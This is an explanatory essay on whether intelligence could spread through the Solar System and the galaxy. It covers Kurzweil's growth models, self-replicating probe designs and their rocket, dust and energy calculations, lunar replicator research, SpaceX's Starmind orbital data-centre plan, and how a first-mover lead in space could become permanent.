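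Kurzweil thought that the real trend was steeper. Computing power had doubled every three years early in the twentieth century and every year by the time he wrote. He explained this by adding the resources spent on computing, N, which also grow exponentially:

N = c₃e^(c₄t) and dW/dt = c₂NV

Ray Kurzweil argued that knowledge now grows as an exponential of an exponential, with each doubling taking less time than the last. He fitted a curve to twentieth-century computing machines and calculated from it that $1,000 would buy the computing power of one human brain around 2023 and of all human brains together around 2049.

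The growth stays finite in both versions, so the curve has no mathematical singularity. Kurzweil considers equations that do reach infinity at a definite date, such as dW/dt = W², but rejects them because matter and energy are apparently finite. Finite matter and energy are also a problem for his own equations, which assume that V can rise forever and that a given amount of computing always yields the same amount of new knowledge. Bostrom points out in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* that matter can store and process information only up to a certain density, so the trend in computer chips must fail sooner or later. In 2000 the physicist Seth Lloyd put the ultimate limit for a one-kilogram computer at about 5×10^50 operations per second. On Kurzweil's fitted curve, $1,000 would buy that much computing power by about 2090.

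The speed of light makes little difference to the model until computers approach such a limit. Before then, knowledge could keep growing exponentially with a fixed amount of matter, as long as each kilogram kept computing faster. Afterwards, computing can grow only by taking in matter from elsewhere, and the speed of light limits how quickly that matter can be reached.

Suppose a civilisation has turned everything in the Solar System, including the Sun, into the best possible computers and wants to keep doubling its computing power every year. After 4.2 years it would need about 18 times as much matter, but its first probes, travelling at the speed of light, would only just be reaching Proxima Centauri. That star and its two larger neighbours together have about twice the Sun's mass. Exponential growth would therefore fail before the probes reached any new matter.

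Over longer distances, a civilisation can reach at most a sphere whose radius is the speed of light times the time t since departure. If matter is spread evenly, the amount inside grows with t³. Each doubling then takes 26% of the time since departure, which is 26 years after the first century and 260 years after the first millennium. Beyond about a thousand light years, growth slows further because the Milky Way is a thin disc and the sphere extends above and below most of its stars. With V fixed at its limit and N growing as t³, knowledge grows with t⁴ in Kurzweil's equation. It would still grow enormously, but each doubling would take longer than the one before.

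In a 2002 talk published by Edge as *The Intelligent Universe*, Kurzweil estimated that intelligence would nearly saturate the Solar System within 200 years and, if light speed were no barrier, fill the whole universe within 300. He got the second figure by multiplying computing power by a thousand every decade for thirty decades, which gives a factor of 10^90, about the number of bits that Lloyd estimated the universe could hold. If light speed is a barrier, a civilisation that set out today could fill at most a region 600 light years across in 300 years, a tiny part of the Milky Way.

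Kurzweil hoped to find a way around the speed of light. He cited measurements from a two-billion-year-old natural nuclear reactor in West Africa, which suggested that the speed of light had changed slightly. Steve Lamoreaux, one of the physicists behind that result, helped to reanalyse the reactor in 2006 and found no significant change. Kurzweil also suggested wormholes, shortcuts through space that general relativity appears to permit. Nobody has observed one, and holding one open long enough to cross would require a form of negative energy that nobody knows how to make in large amounts. Kurzweil labelled the 300-year figure a conjecture. Without a shortcut, his sixth epoch is still physically possible, but reaching even the nearest large galaxy would take millions of years.

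### Would advanced minds turn inward instead?

*The Six Epochs* mentions another futurist, John Smart, who sees the singularity as the result of complex systems' tendency to use less matter, energy, space and time. Smart based his transcension hypothesis, published in full in 2012, on the same tendency. He predicts, contrary to the sixth epoch, that advanced civilisations move into ever smaller and denser computers instead of spreading through space. They would end in something like a black hole, effectively leaving the visible universe.

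Smart argues that the most complex activity has kept moving to smaller places, from galaxies to stars, then to the surface of a planet, to brains, and now to computer chips, doing more with less at each step. He regards black holes as the natural end of this trend because nothing packs matter more densely. Time also runs slowly close to a black hole, so its inhabitants would see the outside universe age quickly. By their own clocks, they might wait only a short time before their black hole merged with others and they met whoever lived there. He compares the process to the growth of an embryo, in which individuals differ in detail but nearly all pass through the same stages.

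Fast minds would have a good reason to stay compact. A message to Proxima Centauri and back takes 8.4 years at the speed of light. The wait would feel like 8.4 million years to a mind running a million times faster than a human one. Such a mind could hardly remain a single mind if it spread across several stars, and it might have little interest in news from its colonies.

A civilisation that followed that reasoning could still send out independent copies, or machines to bring material home. Even with the best possible computers, it could do more with two kilograms of matter than with one, so efficiency is no reason to leave matter alone. Kurzweil expects engineers to miniaturise first, then expand outward when they can shrink things no further. The idea that anyone could live or compute inside a black hole, from which no signal is known to escape, is also speculative.

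The usual reply to Smart is that a single exception would be enough. In the same 2002 talk, *The Intelligent Universe*, Kurzweil said he could imagine one advanced civilisation choosing to stay invisible, but hardly every one of millions. If each of a thousand civilisations independently had a 99% chance of turning inward, the chance that all of them did so would be about 1 in 23,000. On Earth, the exception could be one company or sect that preferred to expand, because one working self-replicating probe might eventually settle a galaxy.

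The calculation assumes that the choices are independent, which Smart denies. If physics made expansion worthless to any sufficiently advanced mind, every civilisation would reach the same conclusion for the same reason. A government able to police everyone could also prevent exceptions within its own civilisation. But Smart's trend in the size of computers doesn't establish that expansion is worthless, and the hypothesis requires it to be worthless to every group that could build a probe, for as long as any such group exists.

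## Could machines from Earth reach other stars and galaxies?

Kurzweil's sixth epoch and the usual reply to Smart both assume that someone could build a self-replicating probe and send it to another star. Nobody can do that today. The argument that people or machines will one day be able to relies on exploratory engineering, which studies designs that known physics permits but nobody can yet build.

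The best-known example is *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013), which asks whether one civilisation could send a probe from a single solar system to every galaxy within reach. Armstrong and Sandberg wanted to show that the absence of visible aliens is more puzzling than people had thought, but the civilisation they considered was our own.

"Eternity in Six Hours" assumes that people will eventually be able to do anything that happens in nature, and that they can automate any task they can perform, including building factories. Because bacteria copy themselves and brains think, the paper treats self-replicating machines and AI as attainable within the next few millennia. Automation then makes very large projects feasible, because machinery that builds more machinery can keep growing until it can take a planet apart.

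Armstrong and Sandberg concede that showing that physics permits a machine is much easier than estimating when, how or whether anyone could build it. They rely on two assumptions to get from what is physically possible to what could be built.

### How small could a replicator be?

Armstrong and Sandberg based their upper limit for the mass of the replicator, the part that does the copying, on the work of Robert Freitas, an American researcher who published the first detailed design for a self-replicating starship. They put the replicator at 500 tonnes, which they regard as a maximum because Freitas assumed so little new technology. Freitas (1980), in *A Self-Reproducing Interstellar Probe*, estimated that each generation would take about a thousand years, given a roughly tenfold improvement in space and manufacturing technology. According to Centauri Dreams, the ship would run on fusion,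 with helium-3 mined from Jupiter's atmosphere. Half its payload would be a seed factory, which would use local resources to build a new ship every 500 years.

Armstrong and Sandberg's own replicator weighs 30 grams. The smallest acorns weigh about a gram, and each can grow into an oak that makes more acorns. DNA stores about 10^21 bits per gram, so the AI and its blueprints might need only a few grams. The rest would be manipulator arms and other equipment for landing on an asteroid, spreading solar collectors and extracting materials from the rock. They point out that centipedes can already crawl over rough ground and roots can draw minerals from it.

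The comparison with an acorn makes replication look easier than it would be on an asteroid. Roots take up dissolved minerals from soil that weather and microbes have broken down over centuries, and an asteroid has no such soil. Barlow (2012), in *Galactic exploration by directed self-replicating probes*, objects to picturing a replicator as a kind of bacterium that "somehow, almost magically" copies itself. Starting from present technology, he expects a collection of different machines: robots that gather material, a slow assembler that refines it, and a large factory that the assembler builds. The mass of the whole probe and the energy needed to launch it rise in proportion to the replicator's mass, so both would be about 17 million times greater for a 500-tonne replicator than for a 30-gram one.

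### Stopping at the other end

A launcher that stays at home can accelerate a probe, but nothing waits at the destination to stop it. Armstrong and Sandberg therefore give each probe a rocket for braking. The relativistic rocket equation gives the fuel it needs:

Δv = c tanh[(I/c) ln(m₀/m₁)]

Here Δv is the speed to lose, c is the speed of light, m₀ is the mass at launch and m₁ is the mass that arrives. I is the specific impulse, in effect the speed at which the exhaust leaves the rocket. It depends on η, the fraction of the fuel's mass that the reaction turns into energy:

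I/c = √(2η − η²)

Fusing deuterium with tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, converts about 0.375% of their mass. After a 5% allowance for engines and structure, the specific impulse is 0.0843c. To stop a 30-gram replicator that is travelling at 80% of light speed:

1. The inverse tanh of 0.8 is 1.099.
2. Dividing by 0.0843 gives about 13.03.
3. The ratio of launch mass to arriving mass is e^13.03, or about 454,000.
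4. Multiplying by 30 grams gives about 13,600 kg.

A rocket weighing nearly fourteen tonnes would deliver a payload about as heavy as a slice of bread. The ratio of rocket mass to payload mass is exponential, so changing the fuel or speed makes an enormous difference.

| Speed to lose | Antimatter (I = 0.567c) | Fusion (I = 0.0843c) | Fission (I = 0.0397c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of light speed | 79 grams | 20 kg | 31 tonnes |
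| 80% of light speed | 208 grams | 13.6 tonnes | 32 million tonnes |
| 99% of light speed | 3.2 kg | 1.3 billion tonnes | 2.9×10^24 tonnes |

The last entry is about one and a half times the mass of Jupiter. Armstrong and Sandberg judge fission sufficient for probes travelling at 50% of the speed of light, fusion for 80% and antimatter for 99%. An antimatter probe would need more than a kilogram of antimatter, but physicists have so far made only billionths of a gram.

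For the fission rocket, Armstrong and Sandberg assume that 90% of the energy theoretically available from uranium-235 can be extracted. They say that current reactor designs could exceed 50%, and admit that 90% may be their least conservative assumption. At 50%, the same equation gives a launch mass of about 3,500 tonnes instead of 31. In their defence, they point out that they ignored other ways to brake, such as a magnetic sail that would push against the target galaxy's magnetic field.

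### The slower journey to the stars

Reaching stars in our own galaxy is much easier, because a probe can travel more slowly and still arrive within centuries. Barlow proposes 1% of light speed, or about 3,000 km per second, which is nearly 180 times the speed of Voyager 1. At that speed, a probe would reach Proxima Centauri in about 420 years. By the rocket equation, stopping Freitas's 500-tonne replicator would take only about 63 tonnes of fusion fuel and engine. A fission rocket at 50% efficiency would add 200 tonnes instead. The fusion-braked probe's kinetic energy would equal about a day and a half of the world's present energy supply, so sending it would not require a Dyson swarm. It would, however, require a launcher far beyond any that exists.

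In Barlow's plan, the first probes go to between 10 and 100 of the nearest stars. Each probe builds a factory and sends out new probes, which travel up to 100 light years at a time. A 100-light-year trip takes 10,000 years, and Barlow allows another 1,000 for building. The probes therefore spread at about 0.9% of light speed and cross the galaxy in roughly 10 million years.

Barlow also proposes keeping the probes under Earth's control. They would report home and take new instructions. Once a century the nearest colonies would send Earth the question "Shall we continue?", and if no approval came for 1,000 years, the whole network would stop building replicators. Humans would stay in control only as long as every factory obeyed, including those whose last instructions were thousands of years old.

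### Dust and launchers

At 99% of light speed, a dust grain of 1.5 billionths of a gram hits with the energy of a grenade. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a probe could survive anything smaller and repair itself, and that anything larger would destroy it. They then work out how many probes someone must launch for one to arrive, on average:

R = e^(dAρ)

Here d is the distance, A is the probe's cross-section and ρ is the number of dangerous grains per unit of volume. For the farthest galaxies R is about 31, which the paper rounds up to 40 probes per galaxy. According to the paper, this would guarantee an arrival, but its formula implies about a one-in-four chance that none of the 40 gets through. Sending about 140 would reduce that chance to one in a hundred and would still be feasible.

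An error in the estimated dust density would have a much larger effect. With ten times as many dangerous grains, R for the farthest galaxies would rise to about 7×10^14. Armstrong and Sandberg say it would then become problematic to reach anything beyond the Local Group, the few dozen galaxies bound to ours by gravity.

The formula also depends on a cross-section of one square centimetre. A 5-kilogram antimatter probe could perhaps fold itself into a needle that thin, but the 35-tonne fission probe would have to be about 18 km long, even if it were solid uranium. A more compact probe would hit far more dust and need a shield. Armstrong and Sandberg mention one possible shield, a light screen flying ahead to ionise the dust and a magnetic field to deflect it, but leave it out of their calculation. Dust is also much denser inside galaxies, so they concede that launching straight from the Sun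 may not work and that the probes might need staging points several thousand light years outside the Milky Way.

The launchers could be coilguns, which accelerate an object along a line of electromagnets. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that half the energy would reach the probe, but they don't give the gun's length. The electronics in guided artillery shells withstand about 10,000 times Earth's gravity. At that acceleration, a probe would need a gun about 140 million km long, nearly the distance from the Earth to the Sun, to reach half the speed of light. Tougher probes would allow shorter guns. Armstrong and Sandberg also suggest lasers or particle beams, which would not need a gun.

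### Taking Mercury apart

The energy would come from a Dyson swarm built with material from Mercury. Half of the planet's mass, spread over a sphere the size of its orbit, would make iron reflectors half a millimetre thick, which is thicker than needed. Work would begin with one square kilometre of solar panels on the surface. Machines would use the power to mine material, refine it and launch it into space, where it would become solar collectors that beam more power back. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a third of the sunlight becomes usable power, that a tenth of that power goes into lifting material, and that each batch takes five years to process and put in orbit. They calculate that dismantling Mercury would take 31 years, with most of its mass removed in the last four.

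Construction is fast because the collectors power the building of more collectors. By Armstrong and Sandberg's figures, each square kilometre of collector supplies enough power in five years to lift the material for about 670 more, so six rounds are enough to surround the Sun. If the area grew only tenfold in each round, the work would still finish in about 85 years. They are therefore right that the exact efficiencies hardly matter, provided that the process can run without people.

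Waste heat could drastically slow the dismantling of Mercury. Armstrong and Sandberg lump refining together with all other losses, and mention the problem of cooling the planet's core without solving it. Lifting most of Mercury into space within four years would take about 10^22 watts, and nine times as much power would go to everything else. If even a tenth of that remainder became heat on the planet, the surface would have to reach roughly 7,000 kelvin to radiate it away, hotter than the surface of the Sun. Keeping the surface at 1,000 kelvin would stretch the job to about 12,000 years, unless the builders did most of the refining in space. That delay hardly affects Armstrong and Sandberg's argument about aliens, but it matters to anyone who expects a race to build a swarm within a human lifetime.

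### What six hours of sunlight buys

The title refers to the fusion case. Sending two probes to each of 762 million galaxies requires about 1.5 billion probes. At 80% of light speed, each 15-tonne probe has 9×10^20 joules of kinetic energy, more than the world's present energy supply for a year, and the whole fleet has 1.4×10^30 joules. The swarm turns a third of the sunlight into power and the launchers waste half of that, so the launch requires six times the fleet's energy in sunlight, which the Sun emits in six hours.

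| | Fission | Fusion | Antimatter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch speed (share of light speed) | 50% | 80% | 99% |
| Launch mass, rounded up | 35 tonnes | 15 tonnes | 5 kg |
| Galaxies within reach | 116 million | 762 million | 4.13 billion |
| Probes per galaxy | 2 | 2 | 40 |
| Solar output needed, 30-gram replicator | 30 minutes | 6 hours | 2.3 hours |
| Solar output needed, 500-tonne replicator | 938 years | 11,400 years | 4,390 years |

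Once built, the swarm would need six hours to collect the energy for the launch, but the journeys would take millions or billions of years. Armstrong and Sandberg don't expect anyone to devote a whole star to the project. They argue that a civilisation living around a few stars for a million years would have enough spare energy to power it many times over.

If the 30-gram replicator is impossible, Freitas's heavy machine would still need only some thousands of years of sunlight (bottom row of the table), which is brief by cosmic standards. Using a fission rocket at 50% efficiency would raise the energy needed for the lighter fleet from half an hour of sunlight to about two days. It would also take about thirty times as much uranium-235 as Mercury probably contains, so the builders would have to find more elsewhere or breed fuel from the more common isotope, uranium-238.

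### The reachable universe

Faster probes can reach more galaxies because the universe is expanding. The reachable universe is the region that something leaving Earth now could ever reach, given the speed of light and cosmic expansion. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021) explains how to calculate its size. In terms of the present distances between galaxies, light that left our location at the Big Bang could only ever travel 62.9 billion light years. It would have covered 46.4 billion of those by now, which is also how far away we can see, so light that leaves today can cover only the remaining 16.5 billion.

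Ord calls the region within that distance the affectable universe. He estimates that it holds about 20 billion galaxies, fewer than 5% of those we can observe. Armstrong and Sandberg's counts are lower, partly because they include only bright galaxies. The *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025) notes that most galaxies in images such as the Hubble Deep Field are already beyond this limit, though we still see light they emitted long ago.

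A craft that kept up half the speed of light, by stopping to refuel along the way, could travel half as far as light can, or about 8 billion light years. Armstrong and Sandberg's fission probes coast instead, and the expansion of space gradually slows them relative to the galaxies they pass, so they reach only about 4 billion light years. A probe bound for a very distant galaxy could therefore arrive with little speed left, and Armstrong and Sandberg consider a one-kilogram probe with no braking rocket for such trips.

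The limit shrinks as space expands, and about three galaxies a year become unreachable. Unlike *Forecast for the Next Eon*, Ord sees little reason to rush, because three galaxies are only about one part in 5 billion of the total. A year's delay would be worth it if it raised the speed of the craft, or the chance of success, by that fraction. Waiting a million years would lose 0.02% of the galaxies, and waiting a billion would lose about 20%. After about 150 billion years, only the Local Group would remain. These figures assume that dark energy is constant, and Ord warns that he would have to redo the analysis if it is not.

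The expansion of the universe also limits how far Earth could keep control. A probe that travels more than about 8 billion light years can never return to Earth or send a message back, even at the speed of light. Seven-eighths of the affectable universe lies beyond that distance. Armstrong and Sandberg think their plan would make distant colonies easier to control than hopping from star to star. One probe flies directly to each galaxy, and its descendants spread from there. Only two or three generations of replicators separate the last colony from the first, so their aims have few chances to drift.

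### Machines that must outlast their fuel

Even a trip to Andromeda would take 5 million years at half the speed of light. That is about a hundred thousand times as long as the Voyager probes, the longest-running spacecraft, have lasted since leaving Earth in 1977. Ord says that a craft would need to resist damage, repair itself or carry spares, and would still have to brake and found a settlement on arrival. He thinks such journeys would be particularly difficult for flesh-and-blood humans.

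Armstrong and Sandberg argue that if a probe's contents can stay inert between stars, they can probably stay inert between galaxies, so the greater distance only makes the trip longer. But their probe must also repair damage from dust, so some part of it has to stay active or reactivate reliably throughout the flight.

Their fuels would also decay on the way, a problem they do not discuss. Half of any stock of tritium decays in about 12 years, so a fusion probe would reach another galaxy with none left. Helium-3, which is stable, could replace the tritium and yield about as much energy per kilogram, though the reaction is harder to start. Half of any stock of uranium-235 decays in about 700 million years. At half the speed of light, a fission probe would cover roughly 400 million light years in that time, and a sphere of that radius contains only about 100,000 of the 116 million galaxies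 on the fission list. Probes going farther could carry uranium-238, which decays more slowly, and turn it into usable fuel on arrival, but a second kind of reactor would then have to start up after billions of years. These changes break no law of physics, but needing them makes a 30-gram payload and its simple rocket look less conservative than Armstrong and Sandberg suggest.

### How close are engineers to a machine that copies itself?

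No engineer has built a machine that can copy itself from raw materials, but Wiley (2011), in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, argues that life proves matter can do it. Carl Sagan and William Newman feared in 1983 that a copying error would produce probes that multiply without limit. Wiley replies that filling the galaxy would take about 100 billion copies, whereas the cells of one human body divide about 10,000 trillion times in a lifetime, and many people never get cancer. He concludes that the risk for the entire galaxy should be about a hundred-thousandth of one person's cancer risk, and lower still if engineers build in checks. This assumes that engineers could match the body's defences against cancer, which evolved over hundreds of millions of years. A runaway probe could also do more harm than a tumour, because its spread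 would not end with the death of a host.

Designs for real machinery mostly begin on the Moon. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982), a NASA summer study, included a self-replicating lunar factory. It would grow from 100 tonnes of technology and supplies, according to *Design Limits on Large Space Stations* (2024). The same review describes a more gradual plan by Philip Metzger and colleagues. Their first robots would make only crude tools, comparable to those of the 1700s, and later deliveries from Earth would improve them. Metzger's group estimates that a self-replicating industry in space could emerge within a few decades.

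Alex Ellery, an engineer at Carleton University in Ottawa, has worked on hardware for self-replicating machines for more than a decade. *Are Self-Replicating Machines Feasible?* defines a universal constructor as a machine that can make any physical product, including itself, given instructions, materials and energy. Ellery regards the RepRap, a 3D printer that makes some of its own parts, as a step towards one. In *Self Replicating Machines on the Moon*, he argues that robots, lathes, mills and printers all depend on electric motors and the electronics that control them, and that everything else is fairly easy to make. A system that could print motors and electronics from lunar material could therefore build nearly any machine, including a copy of itself.

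Ellery (2015), in *Progress Towards a Lunar Self-Replicating Machine*, presented several prototype motors. Space.com's *Self-Replicating 3D Printers Could Build Moon Bases, Fight Global Warming* describes one that was only partly printed. Ellery expected a fully printed version within months but thought the electronics would take much longer. He said making modern chips on the Moon would be "virtually impossible", so he proposed vacuum tubes, the bulky components that computers used before transistors. A vacuum-tube computer would be hard to reconcile with a 30-gram replicator that carries an AI. Carleton University lists more recent work, including a 2024 demonstration of a reactor for extracting aluminium from lunar soil.

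Ellery's forecasts go well beyond these results. In *Self-Replicating Machines are the only means through which to spread*, Ellery (2021) imagines landing one 10-tonne factory on the Moon for $7.5 billion and having more than 1.5 million factories after 13 generations. That total requires every factory to build two more in each generation. In *Self replicating probes in SETI*, he calls self-replication technology "under development and imminent". Printed motors and extracted metals are progress on separate parts of the problem, but they don't show that one system can mine and refine the materials for all its own parts, then make and assemble them.

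Others have worked on the logic of copying rather than the materials. *Mechanical Self-replication* (2024) describes a set of 19 small machines, built from eight kinds of block, that sort and recycle blocks, copy and decode instructions, and build new machines. Computer simulations support the design, but nobody has built it, and making the blocks out of rock is a separate problem.

Partial self-replication would still be very useful near Earth. A lunar factory that made 95% of its own mass could grow from 100 tonnes to a million with about 50,000 tonnes of chips and other parts imported by rocket. A probe at another star would have no supplier, so a single part it couldn't make or replace would end the expansion there.

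## How could expansion into the Solar System begin, and who would control it?

Launching a self-replicating probe would first require large-scale industry away from Earth. The most advanced plan for such industry, on paper, is to put computers in orbit. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, bought his AI company xAI in early 2026 in a deal that valued xAI at about $250 billion, according to Particle.news' *FCC Opens Review of SpaceX’s Orbital AI Data Center Plan*. SpaceX tied the merger to a plan for up to a million satellites that would run AI, according to TechSpot's *Elon Musk reveals SpaceX's 230-foot-wide orbital AI data center satellite* (2026).

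SpaceX called the satellites a "first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization" in its application to the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which quotes the phrase in *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX’s Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026). When Musk announced the merger, he said that factories on the Moon could launch up to 1,000 terawatts of AI satellites a year and capture a meaningful share of the Sun's power. At a constant 1,000 terawatts a year, capturing 1% of the Sun's output would take nearly 4 billion years, so the number of factories would have to grow too. Musk also wants to carry "the light of consciousness" to the stars, which could mean sending people or machines.

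### What SpaceX may launch, and what has flown

On 25 November 2026 the FCC conditionally authorised up to one million of these satellites, which SpaceX calls Starmind. They may orbit at altitudes between 500 and 1,002 km, according to CircleID's *FCC Authorizes SpaceX’s Million-Satellite Orbital Data Center Constellation*. SpaceX had asked the FCC to waive its deployment deadlines, but the FCC set four, which Marcia Smith's *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers* (2026) lists. The last column below is calculated by division and leaves out replacement satellites.

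| Deadline (25 November) | Satellites required | Satellites added per year since the last deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 1 | – |
| 2035 | 100,000 | 50,000 |
| 2038 | 500,000 | 133,000 |
| 2040 | 1,000,000 | 250,000 |

SpaceX would lose the authorisation if it missed a deadline, according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump's FCC Clears Elon Musk's Million-Satellite Plan* (2026). SpaceX's Starlink internet network, the largest constellation ever flown, has just over 11,000 satellites in space. In each of the last two years of the schedule, SpaceX would have to add about 23 times that number.

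The satellites would also wear out after five years, and each would weigh up to four tonnes, according to Mediasat's *SpaceX reveals how its Starmind orbital data centers will look* (2026). A full fleet would need 200,000 replacements a year, weighing up to 800,000 tonnes. If Starship, the rocket SpaceX is developing for the job, carried 100 tonnes per flight, that would take up to about 22 flights a day. There were a little over 300 orbital launch attempts worldwide in 2025.

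SpaceX plans to start much sooner than the licence requires. Musk expects the first launches by the end of June 2027 and very large numbers in 2029, according to La Voce di Venezia's *Starmind*. No Starmind satellite has flown yet. The American company Starcloud launched a satellite with one Nvidia AI chip in November 2025 and trained a small language model on it. Tom's Hardware's *FCC approves Elon Musk’s 1-million-satellite 'Starmind' orbital data center plan* also describes a Chinese computing satellite launched in September 2026 and a Google test in October with four AI chips and 1,000 watts of solar power. One Starmind satellite would have about 250 times as much power as Google's.

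The design is still changing. In June, Musk showed a version that would supply its computers with 120 kilowatts on average and 150 at peak, according to The Straits Times' *Elon Musk shows detailed design of AI data centre satellite*. This was just before SpaceX sold shares to the public, when the company had reason to impress investors. By October the reported figure was 250 kilowatts, which Monitorul de Galati's *SpaceX vrea să lanseze până la un milion de sateliţi* gives as the peak and Naked Science's *SpaceX рассказала, как будут устроены ее дата-центры на орбите* gives as the average, with a peak of 275.

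The US Government Accountability Office lists heat among the main challenges for orbital data centres. A satellite in a vacuum can lose heat only by radiating it. At 97 °C, the temperature that Naked Science says Musk is aiming for, a square metre of surface radiates at most about 1,060 watts, so shedding 250 kilowatts would take about 235 square metres. Monitorul de Galati describes two-sided radiators of about 110 square metres, whose 220 square metres of total surface could shed about 233 kilowatts, slightly too little. The real shortfall would be larger, because sunlight and the warm Earth also heat the radiators. Bigger or hotter radiators could close the gap, so heat doesn't rule the satellites out.

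### The objections of rivals and astronomers

The FCC accepted SpaceX's debris plan only for satellites below 600 km. SpaceX must file a further application, with a final debris plan, before it deploys any above that height. In March, SpaceX's *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026) gave a representative layout of 998,240 satellites, all above 686 km. SpaceX could begin below 600 km under the new licence, but it does not yet have permission to build the constellation it described in March.

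In that layout, half of the satellites would follow 44 rings that pass near the poles, with more than 11,000 satellites in each. The satellites in a ring would be about four kilometres apart and travel at 7.5 km per second, so one would pass a given point every half second. SpaceX answers critics by calculating that its orbits, treated as tubes one kilometre wide, would fill only 0.005% of the space between altitudes of 500 and 2,000 km. This figure is a poor measure of collision risk, because the tubes cross and a broken satellite cannot steer out of the way.

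SpaceX's better argument is its record, with only one inactive satellite in orbit in March out of more than 10,000. It also promised to test satellites at low altitude before raising them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SpaceX gets approval for 1 million data center satellites*. Even so, if one Starmind satellite in a thousand failed at its final altitude, a thousand dead four-tonne objects would remain in orbit, some for centuries.

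Amazon, which is building a rival internet constellation, called the scheme a "lofty ambition rather than a real plan" and complained that it was anticompetitive. SpaceX replied that Amazon was contradicting itself, but both complaints could be true, since a company can discourage rivals from using an orbit that it never fills. Blue Origin, the rocket company founded by Amazon's Jeff Bezos, asked the FCC to state that the licence gives SpaceX no right to particular orbits. SpaceX called this a truism and said it had never sought to exclude anyone.

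The American Astronomical Society said it was "disheartened and dismayed" by the approval. SpaceX aims to make the satellites slightly too faint to see with the naked eye, but large telescopes would still detect them. The FCC ruled that effects on astronomy and the environment were outside its jurisdiction. According to the astronomers, no other US licensing agency can consider these effects either.

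### How much power is 250 gigawatts?

A million satellites at a peak of 250 kilowatts each would produce

10⁶ × 2.5×10⁵ W = 2.5×10¹¹ W

or 250 gigawatts. This is 1.3% of the 1.9×10¹³ watts that humans now use. With the average power of the June design, it would be about 0.6%. For computing, either figure is enormous. Naked Science mentions a two-gigawatt data centre that SpaceX is building in Tennessee, and Starmind at its peak would equal 125 of those.

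Starmind's 2.5×10¹¹ watts would be about 6.6×10⁻¹⁶ of the Sun's output of 3.8×10²⁶ watts. Adding it to present human power use would move civilisation from 0.7279 to 0.7284 on the Kardashev scale. SpaceX would then have to double the constellation about fifty times to reach a complete Dyson swarm.

### Will energy demand push industry off the Earth?

Nachtrieb and Smith (2026) argue that growing demand for energy will push industry into space. One physical reason is waste heat. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, and the Earth can shed more heat only by getting warmer. The planet absorbs about 1.2×10¹⁷ watts of sunlight. If people released 1% as much heat from fuel or nuclear power, the extra heating would be roughly two-thirds of what doubling the carbon dioxide in the air causes. Solar panels on the ground largely avoid this problem because they use sunlight that would have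 warmed the surface anyway, but the sunlight reaching the ground limits how much energy they can collect.

With steady growth, power use after t years is

P = P₀e^(rt)

where P₀ is present use and r is the growth rate. At last year's 1.7%, human power use would reach 1% of the absorbed sunlight in about 245 years. It would equal all the sunlight that strikes the Earth in about 540. On this reasoning, industry has to leave within a few centuries or stop growing.

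Steady growth is a strong assumption, however, and the record does not support it. World energy use grew by about 5% a year in the 1960s and has grown by less than 2% a year over the past decade. Suppose that the growth rate keeps falling, and halves every h years. Power use then approaches a ceiling:

P_max = P₀e^(rh/0.69)

If the growth rate of power use halves every 50 years, which is slower than it has fallen since the 1960s, power use will never exceed 3.4 times its present level. If the rate halves every century, the limit is about 11 times the present level. Waste heat reaches the 1% mark only if each halving takes more than 170 years. Energy demand could therefore level off long before physical limits on Earth forced anyone to leave.

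Automation could also raise the growth rate. Kokotajlo and colleagues imagine a robot economy that doubles every year. If its power use grew as fast, it would reach the 1% mark in six years. The case for leaving Earth therefore depends much more on whether machines can take over most work than on the slow growth of the past century.

SpaceX's own reasons for putting data centres in orbit are more local. According to Naked Science, SpaceX vice-president Michael Nicolls says that shortages at particular sites make it hard to build data centres quickly. Mediasat adds that residents and officials object to the noise, pollution and water use. Faster permits or new power stations would weaken this case. Computing is unusually easy to move to orbit, because a satellite needs only sunlight to run and sends back only data, whereas a steelworks would have to bring in ore and send down steel.

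### How a small lead could become permanent

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse warn that whoever first takes the resources of space could turn a temporary lead into lasting dominance. A head start multiplies when factories can build more factories. In ordinary industry, a company that opens its factory a year before a competitor gains a year of sales, but the competitor can usually still catch up.

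Suppose two rivals have industries that double in the same time D, and one starts earlier by a lead L. When the second rival starts, the first is already 2^(L/D) times as large, and it stays that many times larger for as long as both keep growing. If they take unclaimed material as fast as they can use it, the leader ends up with

share = 1 / (1 + 2^(−L/D))

The table shows what a lead of one year is worth.

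| Growth of both industries | Leader's size compared with rival's | Leader's final share |
|---|---|---|
| 3% a year, like an ordinary economy | 1.03 to 1 | 51% |
| Doubling every year | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| Doubling every three months | 16 to 1 | 94% |
| Doubling every month | 4,096 to 1 | 99.98% |

Armstrong and Sandberg's plan for taking Mercury apart multiplies the area of solar collectors by about 670 every five years. A rival who started five years late would have about 1/670 of the leader's collector area until Mercury ran out. But waste heat might slow the work to thousands of years, in which case a five-year head start would hardly matter.

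The formula overstates the leader's advantage by assuming that the rival grows no faster. Latecomers can copy designs that the leader had to invent, and copying is usually quicker. The leader also keeps its share only if nobody can seize or destroy its machines. The early lunar factories would still import their chips from Earth, so they would depend on whoever makes the chips.

### Three contests, each for a larger prize

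Jordan Stone extends the argument in *3 stages of competition for the long term future*. He expects competition for the Earth, then the Solar System, and then the galaxy, with the winner of each contest entering the next far ahead of everyone else. The ratios below come from standard astronomical values.

| Contest | Power at stake | Compared with the line above |
|---|---|---|
| Human power use today | 1.9×10¹³ W | – |
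| Earth: all the sunlight that strikes it | 1.7×10¹⁷ W | 9,000 times |
| Solar System: the Sun's whole output | 3.8×10²⁶ W | 2.2 billion times |
| Galaxy: the light of all its stars | about 10³⁷ W | about 26 billion times |

Stone puts so much weight on the Solar System because the Sun emits far more energy than reaches Earth. An actor that captured a millionth of the Sun's output would have over 2,000 times the power of all the sunlight that reaches Earth.

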